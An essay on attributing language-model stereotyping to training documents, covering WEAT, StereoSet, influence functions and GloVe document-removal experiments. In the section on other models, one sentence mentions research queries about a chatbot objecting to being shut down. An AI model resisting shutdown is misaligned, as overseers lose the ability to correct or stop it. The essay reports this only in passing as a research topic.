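# Whether stereotyping by language models can be attributed to individual training documents

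## Harms that appear only in aggregate, and what it means to attribute them

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, called its corpus, which is made up of documents such as articles and web pages. The model also learns what people tend to write about women and men, nationalities, religions and professions, and some of that is stereotype. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, describe stereotypes and social biases as harmful associations of specific traits with social identities.

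Data attribution means assigning training documents a share in something the trained model does. If a model leaks private data that it saw in training, some document contained the data, and Weidinger and colleagues point out that a developer can address the leak at its source by redacting or curating the corpus. Stereotyping is harder to attribute. They trace it in large part to corpora that contain harmful language and over-represent some social identities. Somebody could find and delete the documents that contain harmful language, but over-representation is a property of the whole corpus rather than of any single document. Whether anyone can attribute a model's stereotyping to individual documents therefore depends a good deal on the kind of harm and how one measures it.

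### Instance harm and distributional harm

Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, distinguish instance harms from distributional harms. An instance harm comes from a single output that is harmful by itself, such as a slur, while a distributional harm comes from outputs that are harmful in aggregate. Their example of a distributional harm involves the phrase "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself. But if a model refers to doctors as male more often than as any other gender when the context doesn't indicate gender, the pattern could be a harm, and an evaluator can find it only by looking at many outputs together. The aim with slurs is to have fewer of them, whereas addressing a distributional harm usually involves comparing some quantity between groups, such as the average sentiment of the sentences about each.

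Researchers mostly measure stereotyping as a distributional harm. Rauh and colleagues classed 13 of 17 benchmarks for harmful text as tests of distributional harm. Stereotyping can also be an instance harm, because a single output that contains an explicit stereotype may hurt the group described even if no member of that group reads it.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) covers both harms visible in a single answer and harms that appear only across many answers. The paper describes Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow written rules, including one against stereotypes. If Sparrow obeys this rule, it will not state that women make bad scientists. But it could still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists, and a rater who checks one answer at a time would pass every answer.

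The developers tested for such patterns with a score that runs from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it), with 0 meaning an even balance. On Winogender, a set of sentences that tests how a model matches pronouns to people in various occupations, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, a question set about people from different social groups, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. These increases are small, and the developers attributed much of the one on BBQ to the model becoming less willing to answer "I don't know". Still, the training did not reduce the aggregate bias, even though it included a rule against stereotypes in single answers.

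The two harms also differ in which training documents could have caused them. The obvious candidate sources for a slur are the documents that contain it. A model's habit of calling doctors "he" may instead come from a great many documents in which a doctor happens to be a man, most of them true and harmless.

### Two measures of stereotyping

A distributional harm must be quantified before it can be attributed. Much of the work on attribution relies on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) modelled WEAT on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair two concepts.

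A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm computes from the words appearing near it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used vectors of 300 numbers, which the GloVe algorithm had computed from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. They compared two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have a high cosine.

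The test needs two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, for example science words and arts words. It also needs two sets of attribute words, A and B, for example male words and female words. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y)

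A positive d means that the science words are more strongly associated with male words, relative to female words, than the arts words are. Dividing by the standard deviation puts results from different word lists on the same scale. The maximum is 2, which d reaches when all the words within each target set have the same score. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a d of 1.24 for science and arts words paired with male and female words, and 1.81 for male and female names paired with career and family words. For comparison, flowers and insects paired with pleasant and unpleasant words gave 1.50.

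*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT results because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. This is a bigger problem for measuring how biased one embedding is than for comparing embeddings from before and after a change to the corpus, using the same word lists. WEAT also measures word vectors, not the sentences a model produces, so a high d is at most a sign that harmful outputs may follow.

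*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) tests language models more directly. Each item in the dataset gives a context, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and three ways to complete it, here "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, averaged over the groups and professions in the dataset. A score of 50 is neutral because the model prefers each about equally often. A score of 100 means that it always prefers the stereotype, and 0 means that it always prefers the anti-stereotype, which Nadeem and colleagues also count as complete bias. They included the unrelated option to distinguish a fair model from one that picks at random, which would also score 50.

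Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the items, and Nadeem and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of five other workers confirmed its label, which left 16,995. The quality is still uneven. At least one item misspells the name of its group, confuses nationality with race, and offers continuations unrelated to the context. The score remains in use. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which studies models that store their numbers at reduced precision, incorporates it into a bias score on which 0 is best.

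Rauh and colleagues class StereoSet as a test of distributional harm. The scoring supports this, because a preference for "soft" on one item means very little and the finding is the percentage across items. But some of StereoSet's sentences, such as one describing an Arab man as probably a terrorist, would be instance harms if a chatbot produced them.

### A corpus of engineers, and the choice of baseline

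Suppose a very small corpus holds 1,000 documents of one sentence each, all about engineers. In 800 of them the engineer is "he" ("The engineer said he would check the bridge"), and in 200 the engineer is "she". No sentence is offensive, and none makes any claim about women or men in general. A model trained on this corpus learns only the share of sentences that use "he", which is 0.8. If bias is that share minus 0.5, the model's bias is 0.30.

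Using 0.5 as the neutral point is a choice to treat parity as unbiased, as StereoSet does with its score of 50. Another possible neutral point is the share of workers in the occupation who are men. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the word vectors of 50 occupations with US labour statistics for 2015 and found that the female association of an occupation's name rose with the percentage of women in it, with a correlation of 0.90. They call such information veridical, meaning that it matches the world. If 80% of engineers were men, a model that wrote "he" 80% of the time would have no bias when measured against the workforce.

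The labour-force baseline has some merit when the task is to estimate who does which job, but it seems weaker when a model writes about one engineer whose gender nobody has mentioned. The Sparrow developers note that a model which favours stereotypes can falsely characterise individuals as well as reinforce the stereotype. A model that defaults to "he" may be right about most engineers, but it misdescribes every woman among them. An accurate share can also result from past exclusion, which the model then passes on. The data don't determine which baseline to use, so a developer has to choose one and state that choice.

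Removing a document changes the share of "he" by the same amount whichever baseline is used. But the baseline determines whether the document's effect adds to the model's deviation or reduces it, and how large the effect is relative to the total deviation. If 85% of engineers were men, for example, the example model would write "he" slightly too seldom against that baseline, and a document that raised the share would help correct the error.

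### Removing one document, or many

The most direct way to find out what a document contributes is to take it away. A developer trains a model on the whole corpus and measures its bias, then removes the document, retrains from the beginning and measures again. The difference is the document's leave-one-out effect:

leave-one-out effect of z = (bias of the model trained on everything) − (bias of the model retrained without z)

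The effect is positive if the document adds bias. Brunet et al. (2019) call this effect the document's differential bias in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*.

In the engineer corpus, removing one "he" sentence leaves 799 "he" sentences out of 999, a share of 0.7998, so the leave-one-out effect is about +0.0002. Removing one "she" sentence leaves 800 out of 999, a share of 0.8008, for an effect of about −0.0008. A "she" sentence has four times the effect of a "he" sentence because there are a quarter as many. All 800 "he" sentences have the same effect, which is far smaller than the bias of 0.30.

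The group effect extends the definition to a set of documents. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, define it in the same way, by excluding the whole set, retraining and comparing. They subtract in the opposite order, so in their paper a positive number means that removal raises the measure. If a developer removes any 600 of the 800 "he" sentences, 200 of each kind remain, the share falls to 0.5 and the bias falls to zero. The group effect of those 600 sentences is 0.30, the entire bias.

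Group effects need their own definition because one cannot simply infer them from the effects of individual training points. Koh and colleagues note that removing one point from a cluster of similar training points could hardly change the model, while removing the whole cluster could change it a lot.

Both definitions compare the actual model with a hypothetical one, and the answer depends on how the hypothetical model is specified. The removals above shrink the corpus because nothing replaces the missing sentences. If the developer had instead changed "he" to "she" in 300 of the sentences, the share would also have reached 0.5, with half as many documents affected and none removed. Retraining the same neural network can also give a different result each time. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) notes that leave-one-out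 retraining is for this reason not a well-defined target. An effect of 0.0002 could easily disappear in the variation between runs.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document in its corpus. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, offer an estimate that needs only the model already trained. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the estimate for language models by giving one document a small extra weight in training. They work out how the best parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) shift in response, and from that how any chosen measurement of the model shifts. Extending the shift in a straight line until it amounts to one whole document gives the formula. With the sign set so that a positive value means more bias, it reads:

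leave-one-out effect of z ≈ −(1/N) × ∇B(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

N is the number of documents, θ is the model's parameters, and B is the measure of bias. L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, which is high when the model predicts the document badly.

The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the document gradient, which measures how the loss on this document would change with a small change in each parameter. The formula has a minus sign because training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, which lowers the loss.

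The query gradient, ∇B(θ), measures how the bias would change under the same small changes to the parameters. If a document changes only parameters that don't affect the bias, the product is zero and the document gets no share.

The inverse of the Hessian stands between the two. The Hessian, H, is a table of how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters move. One more document can hardly shift the parameters in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the corpus holds them in place, but it can shift them much further where the curve is shallow. Klochkov and Liu suggest that in a language model the sharply curved directions correspond to general features such as sentence structure, which much of the corpus shares, and the shallow ones to specific content. They compare the effect to the weighting schemes of search engines, which discount common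 words. They tested this idea by comparing the gradients of ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, with and without the inverse Hessian. With it, the gradients of unrelated sentences were generally less similar, and the match between a sentence and its own paraphrase stood out more clearly.

The engineer corpus is small enough to calculate this by hand. Suppose the model has a single parameter p, the probability of "he", which training has set to 0.8. The loss is −ln p on a "he" sentence and −ln(1 − p) on a "she" sentence. At p = 0.8, the slopes of these losses are the document gradients, −1.25 and 5, and the average loss has a curvature of 6.25. The bias is p − 0.5, so the query gradient is 1. The formula gives −(1/1000) × 1 × (−1.25) ÷ 6.25 = 0.0002 for a "he" sentence and −(1/1000) × 1 × 5 ÷ 6.25 = −0.0008 for a "she" sentence. Retraining gives the same values to four decimal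 places.

Two features make the formula attractive for distributional harms. Grosse and colleagues explain that the query gradient needs to be multiplied by the inverse Hessian only once, after which each document requires only its own gradient and a dot product. B can also be any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, including an average over hundreds of test sentences, so the method is not limited to single outputs.

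The measure has to be smooth, which rules out some obvious choices. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models learn grammar, could not use the percentage of sentence pairs that a model gets right, because a small change to the parameters either leaves that percentage the same or makes it jump. It instead took the difference between the log-probabilities of the two sentences in each pair, passed it through a smooth function and averaged the results. The StereoSet score also counts preferences, so it would need to be replaced in the same way.

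The agreement in the worked example does not carry over to large networks, because the derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Grosse and colleagues, who applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, point out that large networks have many equally good sets and that developers usually stop training early. In that case, the formula approximates how the model would respond to extra weight on a document while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

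### Three answers, and what a developer would do with each

One position is that stereotyping can be attributed to individual documents, because each has a leave-one-out effect on the bias that can be estimated, and the documents with the largest effects are to blame. The opposing position is that this kind of bias can be attributed only to the corpus as a whole, because it lies in a proportion that no single document sets. A third position allows attribution to defined classes of documents, such as all the sentences that call an engineer "he", provided one states what would have happened to those documents instead. Epidemiologists reason similarly when they estimate what fraction of disease cases would not occur without a given exposure.

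A developer who attributes the bias to individual documents will filter the corpus by ranking the documents and deleting the worst. This is hard to do in the engineer corpus, where 800 sentences tie for worst and deleting one changes the bias by 0.0002. If the bias belongs to the corpus, it makes more sense to keep every document and reweight them, or to rewrite some. Attributing the bias to a class of documents is compatible with either approach, but it requires the developer to name the class and the change beforehand, and to predict how much bias the change should remove. Even in this small corpus, deleting "he" sentences until the two pronouns balance removes 600 of the 1,000 documents, while giving each "she" sentence four times its weight achieves the same balance without removing any.

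## The case that bias can be traced to particular documents

Bias in the engineer corpus is hard to attribute to particular documents because every "he" sentence is interchangeable with 799 others. Real corpora are much less uniform. A newspaper archive contains profiles of physicists, but also football results and recipes that have little to do with gender and science. If a small number of articles cause most of the bias, it makes sense to rank documents by their leave-one-out effects, and a developer could remove a lot of bias by deleting very little text.

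Brunet and colleagues made this case for word embeddings in the founding study of the subject. They estimated the leave-one-out effect, or differential bias, of every document in two corpora. They then removed sets of documents and retrained the embeddings to check the estimates.

### From word counts to differential bias

The method depends on how GloVe works. GloVe doesn't learn from documents directly. It first builds a co-occurrence matrix X, a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. The entry X_ij is a weighted count of how often word j appears near word i, which in this study meant within eight words on either side. GloVe then searches for vectors that satisfy the following as closely as possible:

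w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j ≈ log X_ij

Here w_i is the vector for word i, u_j is a second vector that represents word j as a neighbour, and b_i and c_j are offsets. The fit gives common word pairs more weight than rare ones, up to a ceiling.

The co-occurrence matrix X is the sum of one matrix per document, so removing document k only requires subtracting its matrix X(k). Suppose each sentence in the engineer corpus adds one to a count, so that "engineer" occurs with "he" 800 times and with "she" 200 times. Deleting a "he" sentence lowers the first count to 799 and leaves the second at 200, without any need to reprocess the other 999 sentences.

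The harder step is working out how the vectors would change in response. A standard influence function needs the Hessian for all of GloVe's parameters. The New York Times corpus in this study has a vocabulary of 213,687 words, and each vector holds 200 numbers. This gives GloVe about 86 million parameters, so the Hessian would have about 86 million rows and as many columns.

Brunet and colleagues avoided this by treating u, b and c as constants when they estimated the effect of a removal. (The embedding itself was still the product of ordinary training, in which all the parameters move.) Under this assumption, the vector for word i depends only on row i of the matrix. The Hessian then becomes block-diagonal, which means that it consists of one 200-by-200 table for each word and zeros everywhere else. One can therefore update each vector separately:

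new w_i ≈ w_i − (1/V) × H_i⁻¹ × [∇L(X_i − X_i(k)) − ∇L(X_i)]

V is the number of words in the vocabulary, H_i is the block for word i, and L(X_i) is the loss on row i. The bracket is how much the slope of the loss changes when the document's counts are removed, and the inverse of H_i converts that change into a shift of the vector.

WEAT depends only on the vectors of the words in its lists, and the test for science, arts and gender lists 32 words. For each document, the algorithm updates only the vectors of listed words whose counts the document affects. It then recalculates the WEAT effect size d with the new vectors and subtracts it from the original d. The difference is the document's estimated differential bias. The general formula for influence functions also uses a linear approximation of the bias measure, which this method avoids by recalculating d.

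### Removing the documents and retraining

One corpus was Simple English Wikipedia, with about 17 million words, and the other was New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, with about 976 million. Brunet and colleagues ran two WEATs on each. One measured the association between science and arts words and male and female words. The other measured the association between musical instruments and weapons and pleasant and unpleasant words, which they included as an example of a bias most people would consider benign.

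For each corpus they trained ten embeddings that differed only in their random starting points, estimated the differential bias of every document with each embedding, and averaged the ten estimates. The great majority of documents had an estimated effect close to zero. They then made sets of the documents whose removal should lower the bias most and sets of those whose removal should raise it most. These 40 targeted sets ranged from 10 to 1,000 documents for Wikipedia and from 100 to 10,000 for the Times. They also drew 36 sets at random. After removing each set, they trained five new embeddings and measured the bias again.

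| Corpus | Documents | WEAT test | Average d before removal | r² between predicted and retrained bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English Wikipedia | 29,344 | Science and arts | 0.96 | 0.986 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 29,344 | Instruments and weapons | 0.11 | 0.993 |
| New York Times | 1,412,846 | Science and arts | 1.14 | 0.995 |
| New York Times | 1,412,846 | Instruments and weapons | 1.32 | 0.997 |

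The predictions correlated very strongly with the actual values, with an r² of at least 0.985 in all four cases (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Each figure covers only ten targeted sets from the two extremes, though, and a high correlation is easier to get when the points are far apart. A high r² also doesn't mean the predicted and actual values are equal. When a removal reversed the direction of the bias, the predicted change was too small, although the predictions still put the sets in the right order.

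The comparison with random removal is perhaps better evidence. Of the 40 targeted removals, 38 changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of the 36 random ones, about as many as chance would produce. In six attempts, removing 10,000 random articles from the Times never changed the bias significantly. Removing the 1,000 articles that the method ranked highest, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the bias, so that science words were more closely associated with female words than arts words were.

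The measured bias seems to be spread unevenly through the text. An even spread over 1.4 million articles would give each about 0.00007% of the bias, but the article that contributed most had an estimated effect of 0.38%, more than 5,000 times as much. Brunet and colleagues describe differential bias as decomposing the total bias, though this would require the articles' scores to sum to that total.

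Simpler methods did much worse at finding these documents. One such method calculates WEAT from positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), a score computed directly from word counts that is high when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Removing the ten Wikipedia documents that this method ranked as most responsible reduced the science and arts bias by only 4%, compared with 40% for the ten that the influence function picked out.

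The removals also did little damage to the embeddings. Scores on the analogy test that comes with GloVe, which has items such as "Madrid is to Spain as Paris is to France", did not appear to change. For a developer, this is the main attraction of document-level attribution, at least if the test captures most of what the embedding is for.

### The articles at the top of the list

Brunet and colleagues published the titles of the 50 Times articles with the largest estimated effects on the science and arts test, 25 in each direction. Most of the titles fit the direction of their effect. The articles that add most to the bias are mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers. Several are obituaries, including the top-ranked article, on the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand. Another, "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", lists scientists who were almost all men. "For Women in Astronomy,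 a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about the gap in pay and recognition, ranks second among the articles that reduce the bias most, and many others in that group include interviews with female doctors or scientists.

An article can add to the bias without containing a stereotype. An obituary of an astronomer, for example, uses "he" because the astronomer was a man. A search for offensive language would have missed it, and its high place on the list of articles that add to the bias doesn't suggest that it is false or badly written.

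Some of the most influential articles contain none of the science or arts words in the test, but they contain synonyms of those words together with some of the male or female words. GloVe gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so an article that puts "he" near a synonym of "science" can also move "science" towards "he". A search for sentences containing both a pronoun and one of the test's science or arts words would miss these articles. This is a good reason to calculate influence rather than rely on a reader's judgement about which documents look biased.

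One surprising article on the list is "The Guide", a guide to events on Long Island, which adds to the bias even though it mentions an astronomy event hosted by a group called Woman in Science. The researchers found that only two or three of the 50 articles seemed entirely unrelated to the theme.

### Training noise and the single document

The study removed sets of documents because the effect of removing one would have been too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. GloVe starts from random numbers and several processors update the vectors at once, so two embeddings trained on the same corpus can have quite different cosines between the same words. On the Times corpus, d varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.124, or 11% of its average, while the largest estimated effect of any single article, in either direction, was about 0.5%.

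Averaging over many runs would reduce the noise, but measuring a 0.5% effect at two standard errors would take about 3,500 embeddings trained with the article and as many trained without it. Fixing the random numbers would not have been practical either, Brunet and colleagues explain, because removing all the randomness often means training on a single thread, which is very slow.

The experiments therefore confirm that the method finds influential sets of documents, but the claim about a single article is extrapolated from them. The evidence is mixed even for the smallest sets tested. Of the four targeted sets of ten documents, all from Wikipedia, two did not change the bias significantly. Someone who believes in document-level attribution can reply that an article can have a definite average effect over all possible training runs, even if noise makes that effect impractical to measure. That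 seems right, and the accuracy on sets is some reason to trust the individual estimates. But neither point gives much support to a statement such as "this obituary made this particular embedding more biased", since a different random start would have changed the embedding much more than the obituary did.

### Rare words with a large say in the score

Thirteen of the 50 titles in the list contain "astronomy", "astronomer" or "astronomers". Brunet and colleagues noticed that a large share of the most influential articles either dealt with astronomy or contained "hers". "Astronomy" is the rarest word in the set of science words, and "hers" is the rarest in the set of female words.

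GloVe and WEAT each explain part of this. GloVe fits the logarithm of each co-occurrence count, so losing one occurrence matters more when the count is small. In the engineer corpus, deleting a "she" sentence lowers the logarithm of the "she" count by about 0.005, while deleting a "he" sentence lowers the logarithm of the "he" count by about 0.001. Across the words in the test, a word's rarity strongly predicted how far it moved relative to the others when documents were removed (r² = 0.828 for the logarithm of its frequency).

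WEAT then gives every word in a list the same weight. The female list has eight words, so "hers" counts for an eighth of the female side, the same as "her", even though it is much rarer. In the full English Wikipedia, for example, "her" appeared about 3.7 million times and "hers" 5,706 times, according to Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*. A few hundred articles can hardly affect the vector for "her", but they might noticeably affect the vector for "hers", and through it the whole score.

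The bias may thus appear concentrated in a few documents partly because of the words the test uses. An evaluator who dropped "hers" and "astronomy" from the lists would probably get a different ranking of articles and might need to remove more of them to reverse the effect. Brunet and colleagues conclude that WEAT is open to manipulation. Someone who wanted to report low bias could delete a handful of well-chosen documents, and most of the vocabulary would keep its old associations.

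Rare words also have less certain vectors. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno and Manning (2024) developed a way to estimate the variance of each GloVe vector that comes from sparse data, so that researchers can include it when they test for bias. Researchers could also use these estimates to check whether a shift in the vector for "astronomy" is larger than the uncertainty in its original position.

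### Whether WEAT measures the right thing

If WEAT is a poor measure of bias, then accurately attributing WEAT scores to documents does not accurately attribute bias to them. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives two proofs relevant to this problem.

The first concerns word frequency. WEAT compares words by cosine, which divides by the lengths of their vectors, and those lengths depend on how common the words are. Even if "door" occurs in exactly the same way with "male" as with "female", WEAT will show an association with one of them unless "male" and "female" are equally common in the corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the problem is often small for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora.

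Valentini and colleagues found that the effect of word frequency on measured bias isn't always small. They shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, which removes the associations between words but keeps their frequencies, and trained new embeddings on the result. Common words were still more similar to male words than to female words. Their score, the difference between a word's average cosine with female words and with male words, is simpler than d, but they used the same lists of female and male words as Brunet and colleagues. In d, this distortion should partly cancel if the science words and the arts words are about equally common.

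The second proof concerns the standard deviation in the denominator of d. When each target list holds only one word, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the cosines. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to show how easily one can contrive a result. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman", both times with the largest possible effect size.

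Longer lists make d less erratic, but its denominator still causes problems. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, analysed what d can and cannot detect. Suppose two science words have association scores of 0.1 each and two arts words have scores of −0.1 each. Then d is 2. If all four scores shrink to a tenth of their size, d is still 2, because the standard deviation in the denominator shrinks by the same factor. Individual words can also be strongly biased when d is zero. For example, if one science word and one arts word score 0.2 and the other two score −0.2, d is zero because the two lists have equal averages.

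A document can therefore receive a high attribution score because it changes the spread of the associations, not their strength. An embedding whose d has fallen to zero may also still contain a good deal of bias. The reversal in the Times corpus is a change in the averages of two word lists, and it doesn't show that 1,000 articles accounted for all of the newspaper's association between men and science.

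It is also unclear how confident one should be in any value of d. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that WEAT averages the cosines before testing them, which hides the variation between words and "tends to manufacture false confidence". In one of its examples, the effect size seemed quite large, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying difference in means was 0.005 to 0.061. Brunet and colleagues accounted for variation between training runs, but their significance tests treat the word lists as fixed.

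The estimates still predict well what retraining will do to d, but the errors described here make a change in d weaker evidence of a change in stereotyping. A constant overestimate would largely cancel when d is compared before and after a removal, but not all of these errors are constant. Removing articles that contain "hers" makes the word rarer and also changes which words appear near it, and WEAT can't distinguish the two effects.

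### The same documents under other measures

The best reply to these criticisms is that removing the articles also changed scores that the method had not used to select them. Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the GloVe bias, less than 1% of the Times corpus, and trained word2vec on the rest. Word2vec also makes word embeddings, but it trains a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours and does not build GloVe's matrix. The d for science and arts in word2vec fell from 1.35 to 0.11, and performance on the analogy test did not change significantly.

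Removing the articles also reduced the WEAT bias calculated from PPMI scores, though by less than in GloVe. PPMI involves no training and hence no training noise, so the removals must have changed something in the text itself. Together these results make it unlikely that the articles' effect is just a quirk of GloVe.

As a third check, Brunet and colleagues replaced WEAT with a measure that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016. The measure uses pairs or lists of gendered words to find a direction in the embedding that runs from female to male, then measures how far other words lie along it. Removing either the 10,000 articles that added most to the bias or the 10,000 that reduced it most moved the science and arts words strongly along this axis in the expected directions.

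Removing the articles changed both measures, and this agreement is informative because the two can disagree. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, deleted the main gender direction from three kinds of word embedding. The bias along that direction fell almost to zero, as expected, but WEAT responded more slowly and sometimes moved the wrong way as they deleted further directions. Editing vectors is a different operation from removing articles, and it evidently can lower one measure without lowering the other.

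The checks are still not independent of the original test. They all used the same word lists, including "hers" and "astronomy", and the rare words again moved most along the gender axis. The measure from Bolukbasi and colleagues also has flaws. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the usual version, which relies on cosines, can overestimate bias for the same reason as WEAT, and Schröder and colleagues show that it can miss a biased word entirely. A stricter check would have used science words and gendered words that were not used to choose the articles. There is strong evidence that particular articles drive the association between these words, and moderate evidence that they drive the wider association between men and science.

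### From GloVe to other models

The co-occurrence matrix shortcut works only for GloVe and similar algorithms. A later paper, *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021), proposes a way to use these document scores to reduce bias. Other researchers have applied the idea to models that learn directly from sentences.

Researchers using influence functions for neural networks had assumed that developers test a model with the same loss they used to train it. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, proved that the influence formula holds for any differentiable measure, including a bias score.

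They checked the formula by leave-one-out retraining on a small artificial dataset with three clusters of points. The estimated and actual influences correlated above 0.8 for every point in one cluster, and for 52% and 44% of points in the other two. These results were slightly better than those of the ordinary formula with matching losses, but far from the figures for GloVe.

Silva and colleagues then applied the formula to word2vec embeddings and several WEAT tests, using sentences that Wikipedia editors had rewritten because they were not neutral. The results again include harmless text, such as a sentence about how Maxwell formulated his equations, which strengthened the association between men and mathematics. Many of the sentences that reduced bias were themselves biased in another direction, for example by associating men with art. A low score can therefore come from biases that offset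 each other.

Their most interesting example is a test of racial bias that compares African-American and European-American names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Two of the most influential sentences define Jewish self-hatred and Islamophobia, and neither contains a name from the test. Silva and colleagues found that the African-American names were closer to religious terms than the European-American names were (average cosine 0.12 versus 0.06), so sentences that put religious terms near "hatred" could make the African-American names seem less pleasant. A human reviewer would almost certainly have passed over both sentences because they define prejudice rather than express it.

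To test the ranking on real text, the researchers trained the embeddings further, reversing the effect of sentences that added to the bias and reinforcing those that reduced it. With the sentences as they were before editing, the race score fell from 0.53 to 0.02 and the score for gender and careers fell from 0.48 to 0.01. These reductions are large, but they are weaker evidence about the bias's origins than the GloVe experiments. They show that the selected sentences can change the score, but not that it would have been lower if those sentences had never been in the corpus.

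In *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the influence function to measures of unfair prediction in deep networks, such as how much a prediction changes when only a person's gender changes. They also tested the language models BERT and GPT-2, using StereoSet to measure the outcome. They adjusted these two models with pairs of more and less stereotypical sentences from an outside dataset, because the original training data may be too large or unavailable. They did not trace the models' bias to documents in the training corpus.

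Grosse and colleagues studied much larger models, which required a more compact approximation of the Hessian. They also computed each document's gradient once and reused it for dozens of queries. These queries concerned general behaviour, such as a chatbot's objection to being shut down, rather than stereotyping.

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, attributed biased text to whole datasets rather than individual documents. They used a language model of 125 million parameters and eight pretraining datasets. Their method trains the finished model in reverse on one dataset at a time, so that it gets worse at predicting that dataset, and then measures how its loss on a set of gender-biased sentences changes. They also changed the counterfactual so that a model trained without a dataset still goes through as many training steps as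 the original, with text from the other datasets replacing the removed text. This prevents a large dataset from appearing influential merely because removing it leaves less to train on.

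## The case that bias belongs to the corpus and not to any document

Brunet and colleagues scored single articles, and Isonuma and Titov scored whole datasets, but both treated bias as something particular texts contribute. Other researchers see it as a property of the whole corpus. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), for example, attributes social biases in language models to properties of the distribution of text they learn from.

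Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, looked for individual training examples behind a model's biases and mostly failed to find them. They studied a harmless kind of bias, the tendency to give the same answer when many would be acceptable. When they asked the openly released model Olmo-3-7B-SFT to choose a random popular butterfly, it answered "Monarch" 30 times out of 30. It had a strong preference of this kind on 1,590 of 4,442 prompts. For each of these, they searched the model's fine-tuning data (example conversations from a later stage of training) for a short reply that gave the same answer to a similar request. They found some clear matches, such as a reply that offered 42 as a random number, but for the large majority of prompts no single example stood out. They concluded that the cause was more likely spread across many examples.

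This is fairly weak evidence about stereotyping. The search left out the pretraining data, even though most of the preferences that survived a rewording of the question were already present before fine-tuning. It also relied on matching words, which would have missed some of the most influential articles in the New York Times corpus. The better case that bias belongs to the corpus consists of four arguments about what a distributional harm is. Some have published defenders, and others follow from the arithmetic of examples like the engineer corpus. Separately, some researchers have measured how a corpus statistic affects a model's behavior.

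### Innocent sentences

A distributional harm is a difference between groups, so Rauh and colleagues consider the output "he was a doctor" harmless by itself. They discuss only outputs, but the same reasoning seems to apply to training text. "The engineer said he would check the bridge" is as harmless in the corpus as in a model's output. The harm lies in how often "he" appears compared with "she", and a single sentence has no such ratio. Someone could read all 1,000 sentences in the engineer corpus and object to none of them, and the model would still have a bias of 0.30.

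This is a good argument against looking for the source of a bias by reading documents one at a time, but it doesn't show that the documents have no effect. Each document could be unobjectionable on its own and still add slightly to the bias.

### Effects that depend on the other documents

In the engineer corpus, a "he" sentence adds 0.0002 to the bias and a "she" sentence subtracts 0.0008. These numbers depend on the rest of the corpus as well as on the sentence. If there were 200 "he" sentences and 800 "she" sentences, the model would write "he" too rarely, and the same "he" sentence would move it closer to parity.

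| "He" and "she" sentences | Bias | Effect of one "he" sentence on the bias | Effect of one "he" sentence on the distance from parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 200 | +0.30 | +0.0002 | +0.0002 |
| 500 and 500 | 0 | +0.0005 | −0.0005 |
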